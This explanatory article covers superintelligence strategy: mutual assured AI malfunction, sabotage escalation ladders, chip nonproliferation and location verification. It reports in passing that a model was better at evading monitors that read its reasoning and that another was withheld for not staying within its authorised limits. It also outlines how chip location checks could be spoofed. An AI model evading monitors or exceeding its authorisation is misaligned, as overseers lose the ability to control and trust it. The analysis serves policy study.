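# Superintelligence strategy: deterrence, nonproliferation, competition and agreed limits

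## What superintelligence is and why states treat it as a security question

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Since 2024, a number of writers have asked how governments should prepare for it, because the first state to have such a system might gain power over all the others, or might lose control of it and harm everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a much-discussed answer, proposes that states deter one another's bids for dominance, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, and compete in economic and military strength. Other proposals are for one country to race for an unassailable lead, for the major powers to agree not to build superintelligence, or for governments to leave developers alone.

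A more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system that can do the intellectual work of a typical person, but its definition varies between people and keeps changing. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks set a much higher standard for superintelligence, which must be better than all the world's experts at virtually everything, including weapons research, AI research and running a business. The term is useful to strategists because a system that met this standard would plausibly upset the balance of power between states. AGI is less useful to them because abilities arrive unevenly. Hendrycks and colleagues point to models in 2024 that solved complex physics problems but could not reliably count the r's in "strawberry". They advise governments not to wait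 for AGI but to watch for AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, do expert-level virology or conduct AI research fully autonomously.

### Intelligence recursion

Autonomous AI research matters most to the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which expects superintelligence to arrive through it. The paper uses "intelligence recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research and development, in which many AI systems design the next generation. The term doesn't cover a laboratory where AI helps human researchers, however much it helps.

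"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. On paper, 10,000 copies of it would do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. The paper assumes that overall progress would speed up only tenfold, which would put a decade of AI development into one year. The speed-up would surely be far less than a millionfold, since research also needs experiments, which take chips and time that extra researchers do not supply. But the paper does not derive the tenfold figure, and if the true factor were two, rivals would have much longer to notice and react.

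Alan Turing suggested as early as 1951 that machines with human abilities would soon outstrip people, and the mathematician I. J. Good later called a rapid cycle of machine self-improvement an "intelligence explosion." Newer writing calls the self-improvement cycle a "recursion," which becomes an explosion only if the improvements come fast enough and do not quickly level off. Even a recursion that did level off might put its owner well ahead of everyone else.

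### Three threats

The debate turns on rogue actors, loss of control and rival states.

Rogue actors are terrorist groups and small pariah states. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what a similar group could do with step-by-step AI guidance on designing a pathogen, or with an AI that searches for flaws in a power grid's software. They think the attacker has the advantage in both fields, because cures take longer to develop than new pathogens take to spread, and operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave software unpatched for years. Great powers share this fear. Biological weapons are "poor man's atom bombs", as Hendrycks put it in the interview with Frazier and colleagues. They appeal more to weak actors than to a superpower,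 so even bitter rivals have a reason to cooperate in keeping them scarce.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could happen slowly, as companies and armies hand over decisions that would be too damaging to take back. Someone could also deliberately release a capable agent without safeguards, or a recursion could move too fast for the people supervising it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people start a recursion at full throttle, losing control is "highly likely and the default". Their support for this claim is weaker than the wording suggests. They observe that present safeguards are only partly reliable and that nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. They add that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, the three most-cited AI researchers, regard an intelligence explosion as a credible risk, which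 is a much weaker claim than saying that loss of control is the default outcome.

Even someone who doubts the "default" may object to the risk that officials might accept in a race. Before the first atomic bomb test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest tolerable probability at three in a million. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a government afraid of coming second in AI would probably accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of catastrophe.

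The threat from rival states is partly economic. If capable AI can do the work of skilled staff, a country can in effect add workers by buying AI chips. The military threat is more alarming, because superintelligence would speed up weapons research of every kind. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for example by suddenly wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear arsenals would still be a working deterrent. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have an advantage decisive enough to overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

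According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's security if it loses control. On this reasoning, one country's research programme becomes a security problem for another before it has produced any weapons. The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, in which superintelligence stays under control and proves very useful but gives nobody a decisive advantage. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks replies that anyone relying on this outcome is betting that few destabilising scientific breakthroughs remain to be found, and he doubts that governments would take that bet.

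### Deterrence and the nuclear precedents

Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from nuclear strategy. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as a thick vault discourages bank robbers. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, as the prospect of prison can discourage robbers even when the vault is thin. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is mostly denial, because the rival stands to lose the project itself. It becomes partly punishment when it extends to assets unrelated to AI.

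Either kind of deterrence needs a red line, a stated or understood threshold that triggers a response when crossed. Both sides know when a tank column crosses a border, but it is far harder to tell from outside, and perhaps from inside as well, when AI-assisted research becomes an intelligence recursion.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is deterrence by punishment at its most extreme. Each nuclear power keeps enough weapons safe from a surprise attack, many of them on submarines and mobile launchers, to destroy the attacker in retaliation, so neither side gains by striking first. This makes defences dangerous, because a state that could shoot down the retaliating missiles might be tempted to strike. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their anti-missile systems by treaty in 1972 for that reason. Hendrycks and colleagues list inventions that might give one state a decisive advantage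 by removing its rival's ability to retaliate, including AI that reveals submarines in a "transparent ocean", AI that locates mobile launchers, and a working missile shield.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which a state that seeks AI dominance expects rivals to sabotage its project. The resemblance to mutual assured destruction (MAD) is loose, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he uses the acronym largely as an allusion. A closer precedent may be the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

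International efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members agreed not to build any and accepted international inspections, and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Separately, exporting countries coordinate their controls on sensitive materials through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The treaty's record is respectable but incomplete, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and North Korea left and built bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the treaty as an agreement to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands, which stretches it somewhat, because its terms concern which states may have the bomb. States had no general duty to keep such weapons from non-state groups until a UN Security Council resolution in 2004.

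### How the debate arose

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays that predicted superintelligence within the decade and urged the United States to build it first. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though Hendrycks and colleagues describe the project's goal as superintelligence. Their paper followed in March 2025, largely as a reply.

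Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues two reasons for the paper's timing. AI systems trained to reason at length were improving fast at software and science, and he wanted officials to have a strategy ready when they looked for one. China had also closed much of the gap with the United States, so a plan that assumed a comfortable American lead no longer looked sound. According to the paper's abstract, MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but two weeks after publication Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China thought in these terms. In early 2025, sabotage deterrence was a forecast of how states would reason, and no state had announced it as doctrine.

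The three authors come from different parts of the field. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and was also advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when the paper came out. Eric Schmidt ran Google and later chaired a US national commission on AI and security. He became chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company, the month the paper came out. Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and has government clients.

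Wang's position has changed the most. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, messaged him in April 2025, a month after publication. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta went on to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and that Wang gave up the top job there, kept a board seat and took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), in *Fortune*, reported that he was still Meta's chief AI officer in October 2026. The paper warned that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way, and Wang now runs an AI laboratory at a company planning capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because he and his co-authors never expected companies to halt voluntarily, but it does give him a large stake in where anyone draws the red line.

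### Frontier AI at the end of 2026

The systems on sale in late 2026 fall short of superintelligence, but they have come a long way towards the three abilities that governments were advised to watch. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model, along with the cheaper Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both models "Critical", the top level, for cybersecurity and "High", one level lower, for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released externally with a High rating for AI self-improvement. When the company defined that level in April 2025, it meant roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is some way from AI recursively improving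 itself. In some tests Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These are a company's judgements of its own products, and outsiders can be unsure whether they are too high or too low. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating for biology, but without much confidence. OpenAI's recent conduct provides other evidence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not stay well enough within what it was authorised to do. The company also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Anthropic has reached this level too. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), restricts Mythos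 5.2, the same model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, to organisations it has vetted.

### Four positions

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their strategy with three others, all of which they describe as an opponent would. For example, they portray supporters of a moratorium as trusting in a voluntary halt without verification, meaning ways to check compliance without relying on trust. Yet their paper cites a 2024 report on such checks by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. The table describes each position in terms that its holders could accept.

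| Position | What its holders fear most | What they would have states do |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, nonproliferation and competition | One state's bid for dominance, whether it ends in a decisive advantage or in loss of control | Threaten to sabotage such bids, keep AI chips and dangerous models from rogue actors, and build chips and military strength at home |
| A decisive lead | A hostile rival reaching superintelligence first | Concentrate chips and researchers in a national effort and get there before the rival |
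| Agreed limits | Loss of control over a system that nobody can stop | Halt development, at once or at a danger threshold, by agreement among the major powers |
| Hands off | Rules that slow domestic companies, let China win and concentrate power | Require no safety tests, lift export controls on chips, and let companies publish their models' trained parameters |

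## Deterrence: threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence

The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) begins with a government that learns a rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival will either control the system or lose control of it, and both outcomes threaten the government's survival. The project depends on large and fragile datacentres, so the government can probably disable it and will threaten to do so. The rival can foresee this, so it holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues made the argument in a few pages. Its fullest defence is *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reply to critics. Khoja thinks it perhaps makes the case for deterrence better than the original paper did.

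### Why a rival would not wait

Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about how fast superintelligence might invent weapons than about any particular weapon, because a rival that found a countermeasure to one would soon face the next. They also think no rival could rely on the good intentions of a superintelligence's owner. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. And if the owner lost control of the system, the owner's promises would be worthless and its allies would be in danger too.

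One objection is that the leading states are too close together for any of them to dominate. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 essay by Wildeford and Delaney, put China only about six months behind the United States. Khoja replied in a comment under the essay that the gap in capability matters more than the gap in time, and can grow while the gap in time stays the same. At the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues assume, six months would bring five years of ordinary progress. If research only doubled in speed, six months would bring one year of ordinary progress, a gap that a rival could probably tolerate. So the argument depends on a fast intelligence recursion, and even then it is disputed whether the first state to finish one would dominate the others.

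Governments would also have to understand the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, so they can start without a theory of superintelligence. This seems right, but ordering an attack on a nuclear power is far less routine than preparing one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an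 intelligence explosion.

### Why the project would be exposed

Frontier AI projects are hard to hide, at least for now. Eric Schmidt said in March 2026 that the standard new datacentre draws around 400 megawatts and is about half a mile long and 500 feet wide (The Singju Post, 2026). He put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity, including hardware and software, at around $50 billion. Hendrycks and Khoja add that such sites give off too much heat to be easily built underground. They also describe security at most AI laboratories as lax and say the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

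A developer could fix many of these weaknesses, but it would have to spend time and money on the fixes while its competitors put theirs into research. On this account, developers in a race will stay vulnerable because they don't want to fall behind. Critics doubt that the vulnerability will last, or that sabotage would stop a well-funded project for long.

### Why the would-be leader might hold back

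Even a state that expects sabotage may decide to go ahead. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his colleagues objected that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well try.

Suppose a state will bid for superintelligence whenever the chance of success, multiplied by the value of winning, is greater than the cost of the attempt. If it values dominance at 50 times that cost, it will go ahead at any chance above 2 per cent. The threat of sabotage would therefore deter it only if the sabotage were almost certain to work.

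But the objection overlooks that a state can go on building and selling ordinary AI if it gives up the bids for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter, such as an intelligence recursion. If it makes such a bid and a rival attacks its datacentres, it might lose that business too. Winning may also be worth less than it seems, since a state that rushes through a recursion could lose control of the resulting AI. How much less depends on how likely loss of control is, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

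Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race whatever the consequences. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If other states reserved their worst threats for an intelligence recursion, the rival might choose a less dangerous method. And if it refused every request for talks or inspection, everybody would know what it intended. These benefits come from delay and better information more than from deterrence, but a few years' delay could be valuable.

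### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, and call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack".

The bottom rung is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building, where, and how far it has got. Khoja suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft only reduces the threat that the rival will dominate. The rival's project carries on undamaged and a second state now has the same dangerous system, so the risk that someone loses control of it has, if anything, gone up.

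The next option is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers secretly interfere with a project so that the finished system is worse than its developers expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Training a large AI model is unpredictable even without sabotage, so the developers may blame a failure on bad luck. This makes a crisis less likely, but it also weakens the deterrent, because a government may mistake the attack for a bug. Covert sabotage can therefore stop a particular project, but it discourages the next one only if governments have come to expect sabotage.

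An overt cyberattack might disable the power or cooling that a datacentre relies on, and the victim would know that the damage was deliberate. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will tell one another beforehand what they would not accept, but they think that if talking fails, an early, limited attack of this kind can show a rival that it has crossed a line.

The next step in escalation is a physical strike on a datacentre. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary and treat them as a last resort. The possibility matters even if nobody launches one, because a state then knows that resisting cyberattacks will not make its project safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

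Wider hostilities are at the top of the escalation ladder. A state might threaten assets unrelated to AI, or begin the older kinds of escalation that lead to war between great powers. Some states could reach this stage quickly because they have few milder options. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

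### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states left to themselves might attack too early or on bad information. They blame this on the race to superintelligence, which they think would provoke sabotage whether or not anyone had a theory about it. They want to add measures that make the sabotage more predictable and less violent.

The simplest measure is for both sides to understand the escalation ladder, the steps by which a crisis might worsen. Nuclear powers tried to work out these steps during the Cold War so that neither side would misread the other's moves. Similarly, a government that finds foreign code in one of its datacentres should be able to recognise it as a warning about a particular AI project, not the start of a war. Each state would have to say which projects it found threatening and update that list as the technology changed, though it is an open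 question whether rivals could agree on which projects belong on it. The arrangement would also have to be limited to a few fairly cautious governments. Deterrence therefore depends on nonproliferation, since a rogue actor with a large stock of AI chips might ignore the ladder altogether.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to develop better ways to disable AI projects through cyberattacks. A government that can stop a datacentre by several remote methods has less need for missiles, and a cyberattack may disable the datacentre without killing anyone. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a nuclear power would always respond calmly to a damaging cyberattack.

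Building datacentres far from cities would make a missile strike on them less deadly, which is also why the superpowers put many of their missile silos in remote places. A less deadly strike would be easier for a government to order. That is uncomfortable, but it may help deterrence, because a threat to hit an isolated building is more believable than a threat to hit a suburb.

A stranger proposal is for states to leave their datacentres unfortified. A state that buried its main AI site would seem determined to go ahead whatever others did, and would alarm its rivals much as a missile shield does. Khoja suggests that rivals could forbid such a site by threatening to attack any project that tried to build one. He also points out that a state can protect a project without fortifying it, by threatening all-out retaliation against whoever sabotages it. He calls this "effective hardening", and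 thinks it is plausible but destabilising.

The same defences can serve several purposes, which makes them hard to interpret. A laboratory needs security good enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing its models, though not necessarily good enough to keep out a great power. Precautions against the AI itself can also make sabotage harder. When OpenAI cut its most capable systems off from the internet in 2026, it was trying to contain them, but it probably also closed some of the routes that a foreign intelligence service would use. From the outside, a laboratory being careful with its AI may look a lot like one preparing to withstand sabotage.

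Inspection would help with this. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations. (The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty.) Inspectors would try to tell a forbidden project from a datacentre that merely runs chatbots, so that nobody attacked a harmless datacentre. Few governments would let foreigners read their most sensitive code, so the proposed solution is an AI inspector that examines the code on site and reports only whether the project complies. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that this is speculative. Each side would also first have to satisfy itself that the inspector was honest.

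Less ambitious kinds of openness might come sooner. Khoja suggests that states could agree to keep their compute in a few large sites, and to disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is used for. They would give up some efficiency and secrecy in exchange for being able to monitor one another easily.

Joint off-switches would go further by letting more than one power shut a project down. A rival that could stop a recursion with a switch would not need to break in or send missiles, and there would be much less for anyone to misread. But a state that accepted such a switch would have to trust its rival not to use it in a trade dispute. That requires better relations than the other measures do, so joint off-switches would probably be among the last measures states adopt. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaty, while the more stable versions include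 verification and enforcement.

### Prediction and recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the original paper was predicting that states would behave this way or recommending it. Khoja conceded in his comment under their essay that the paper could have been clearer, and he separated the two claims.

His descriptive claim is that states have the military means to watch and cripple any AI project that needs a vast concentration of compute, and that they have a motive to do so if the project threatens to leave them far behind or seems likely to escape its owner's control. His normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as circumstances change. That would take some effort, because future AI may need less concentrated compute and developers may improve their security.

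Khoja's descriptive claim is weaker than the original paper's claim that MAIM is the default. A state may have both the means and the motive to wreck a rival's project without the rival giving it much thought. Deterrence begins only when the rival expects an attack and changes its plans, and there is little public sign of that in Washington. In November 2025 an executive order compared the country's task in AI to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and in September 2026 President Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins AI wins". Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article, cites both and uses the sabotage argument against him, arguing that racing makes a country less secure if an open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke attacks on its datacentres.

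A defender of MAIM could reply that nobody has crossed the line yet. Schmidt said in March 2026 that recursive self-improvement was not happening yet, and OpenAI's rating of its November models still falls well short of it. The threat of sabotage has nothing to stop until somebody is about to start recursive self-improvement. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the descriptive claim untested.

Schmidt's remarks that day do not sound as if he expects sabotage. He wanted the United States to win the AI race and to do "whatever it takes". He said he was not suggesting slowing anything down, and that no government could stop or control AI development. He may have meant the technology as a whole rather than any single project, and the 2025 strategy did tell countries to compete hard. But a state can't enforce MAIM unless it can stop a rival's project, and Schmidt, as a co-author of the idea, might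 have been expected to mention that exception.

The recommendation can hold even if the prediction is wrong. If governments are not yet planning around their mutual vulnerability, people who think they should be have more reason to press them to do so. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's advocacy arm, has called on policymakers to implement the strategy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who want states not to race at all, like the idea because mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a racing state slows its rival while speeding itself up.

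Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks on anyone's AI facilities. They want states to prepare well enough that attacks never become necessary. This is the usual defence of deterrence, but the preparations will deter nobody unless the state is willing to use them.

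If a state attacked a rival's datacentre today, most people would side with the datacentre's owner. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI is a normal, legitimate activity, while firing missiles at a datacentre is far outside accepted behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but people came to accept nuclear deterrence after two atomic bombings had shown them what the weapons did, whereas MAIM requires opinion to change before anyone has seen a superintelligence.

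Preserving mutual vulnerability also has a drawback for whichever state is ahead. Wildeford and Delaney point out that it would lock in the current balance of power and rule out using AI to make the world more liberal and democratic, an option an American government might not want to give up. The United States could instead threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its sites and keep its rivals uncertain about its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than practising MAIM without firm understandings about red lines and the escalation ladder.

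### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, visible attacks, knowledge of who launched them, and near-certain retaliation. They judged that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja think much of this list is beside the point. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before the danger has matured, not to retaliate afterwards, and they compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A state that disables a rival's project in time has nothing to retaliate for. Deterrence also doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur, because a government deciding whether to start a recursion faces the same chance of losing the project either way. Khoja adds that MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI, and that a state whose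 project has been sabotaged can generally still sabotage the other side's.

This addresses the points about attribution and about retaliation surviving a first strike, but not those about red lines, visibility and the chance that an attack will fail. Khoja agrees that limited visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. He thinks these are not problems yet, because security is terrible and there are few frontier datacentres, but he expects that states will eventually have to deal with them.

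A government that must act early needs a clearer view of what its rival is doing. A government under nuclear attack can respond to missiles already in the air, but one that fears a rival's AI has to act on a forecast. If it waits for proof, the rival may already have superintelligence, but acting sooner may mean attacking a project that was never going to succeed. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold emphasizes this problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the problem exists but say it comes with any race to superintelligence.

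MAIM also has an advantage over nuclear deterrence. A single failure of nuclear deterrence could kill hundreds of millions of people, whereas a botched or mistaken act of sabotage might set one state back a few months, provided that nobody escalated, and the two sides could still talk afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja also don't expect MAIM to last as long as nuclear deterrence, which has had to hold for generations. They hope it can hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

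### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues want to delay superintelligence, not prevent it for ever. They hope that ordinary AI will make countries richer in the meantime, and that governments with more to lose will be more open to détente. States could then deliberately begin an intelligence recursion, after negotiating how to share the benefits. It would proceed slowly, with several countries supervising it and a low tolerance for risk.

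Such a recursion would, in theory, address both fears behind MAIM. No state would dominate the others, because none would own the result. Supervisors could check each generation of AI before it designed the next, so they would be more likely to notice if they were losing control. The slow pace would give researchers more time, but they would still have to find out how to control systems cleverer than themselves.

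The plan has little detail on how states would get from the standoff to the supervised project. Hendrycks and Khoja offer part of an answer. They doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop cheating, and they don't expect governments to hurry into inspections without a strong reason. The threat of sabotage would give them one, and inspections could gradually replace spying. It remains unclear how the arrangement would hold once the recursion had begun. Each supervising country would gradually learn much of what it needed to leave and finish alone, so the threat of sabotage would probably have to stay in place until the end.

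In March 2026, Schmidt described a grimmer path to cooperation. Asked whether he still thought the world might need a modest Chernobyl-like disaster to wake up to the dangers of AI, he said yes, but stressed that he was not endorsing one. He imagined a biological or nuclear attack made possible by AI, hopefully a small one, after which the leaders of China and the United States would meet because they were "all in it together".

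## Nonproliferation: keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states

The threat of sabotage would do little to prevent the kind of terrorist attack that Schmidt imagined. Threats can change a government's intentions because it has datacentres, an economy and a population to lose. Terrorist groups have much less to lose, and their response to a threat is harder to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to limit what rogue actors can do, whatever they intend. This reasoning fits terrorists better than pariah states. North Korea's rulers have a country to lose, and threats have presumably restrained them before. But deterrence that usually works may not be enough when a single failure could start a pandemic.

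The proposal has three parts. Compute security means knowing where AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Information security means protecting models and research ideas from theft and leaks, and AI security means building safeguards into the models that companies offer to the public. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each of these measures to be imperfect, but hope that together they will give governments enough time to stockpile protective equipment and make infrastructure harder to attack.

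### Compute security

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Few companies can make the best chips, and inspectors can count chips, whereas algorithms can be sent by email. The paper also cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its performance on standard tests. A rogue actor with few chips could therefore hardly train a leading model. It might still run a stolen or downloaded model, which takes far fewer chips, so governments could not rely on compute security alone.

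The first step is to keep better records of high-end chips. A company selling them would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale or move to the authorities. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already licenses sensitive exports, so Hendrycks and colleagues think such a scheme could start quickly.

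More officers would then have to check the records by visiting datacentres to see whether the declared chips were there. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras like those used by nuclear inspectors could monitor the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared datacentres easily, which is more plausible for a huge training site than for a few racks in an office building. If an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, officials would verify its disposal, since it might otherwise be secretly resold.

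Chips, unlike uranium, can also run security software. Manufacturers could update a chip's firmware, the code closest to the hardware, so that the chip reported its location or needed periodic permission to keep working. Apple can already disable a stolen iPhone remotely in a similar way. Firmware could also let a chip run models but not train them, or connect only to approved chips, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. Manufacturers could add seals and motion sensors that shut the chip down if somebody tampered with it. Hendrycks and colleagues present these features as a way to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that still work.

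### How to check where a chip is

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate AI chips because the signals often don't reach inside a datacentre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that faking them can cost as little as $200. It favours timing a message to the chip and back instead.

A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret cryptographic key, to show that the right chip has answered, and the server times the round trip. The online essay *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* takes the speed of a signal in optical fibre as 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is at most 400 km from the landmark. In general:

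maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the route adds delay. The 400 km limit also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio waves in air travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so someone cheating with a chain of microwave relays could extend the limit to nearly 600 km.

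A quick reply can rule out distant locations for a chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* includes an example from Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is well over 1,500 km from mainland China, so a chip that answers a landmark there within 15 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. Ruling out a country is harder near its border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 4-millisecond reply to a landmark there could come from Vietnam or China. Officials would need a much faster reply, or replies to several landmarks that together placed the chip inside Vietnam.

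A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply to a location check, which makes the chip seem further away than it is. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), this would probably produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. But network congestion also delays replies from chips that haven't been smuggled, and a chip that doesn't reply might be in a smuggler's datacentre or not yet unpacked. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would have to send someone to check, and it is short of money and staff.

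Speeding up a reply is harder. IAPS warns that an adversary with private fibre lines could reply faster than regulators expect from the public internet. This would matter if regulators assumed typical internet speeds to get a tighter estimate, but it would not get around the 400 km limit, which already assumes the fastest possible signal in fibre.

The secret key may be a bigger weakness. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* notes that someone with physical access to the chip might extract it. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The paper proposes identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and its prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key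 is on the chip itself and very difficult to remove. A smuggler would need highly specialised tools, which a state could probably obtain but most terrorists could not.

Location checks are imprecise even when nobody tries to cheat them. IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best case of about 20 miles from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That is good enough to tell most countries apart. IAPS thinks a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

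A correct location also does not show who is using the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use chips abroad without importing any. A terrorist group could do the same under a false name, so chip checks would have to be combined with checks on cloud companies' customers.

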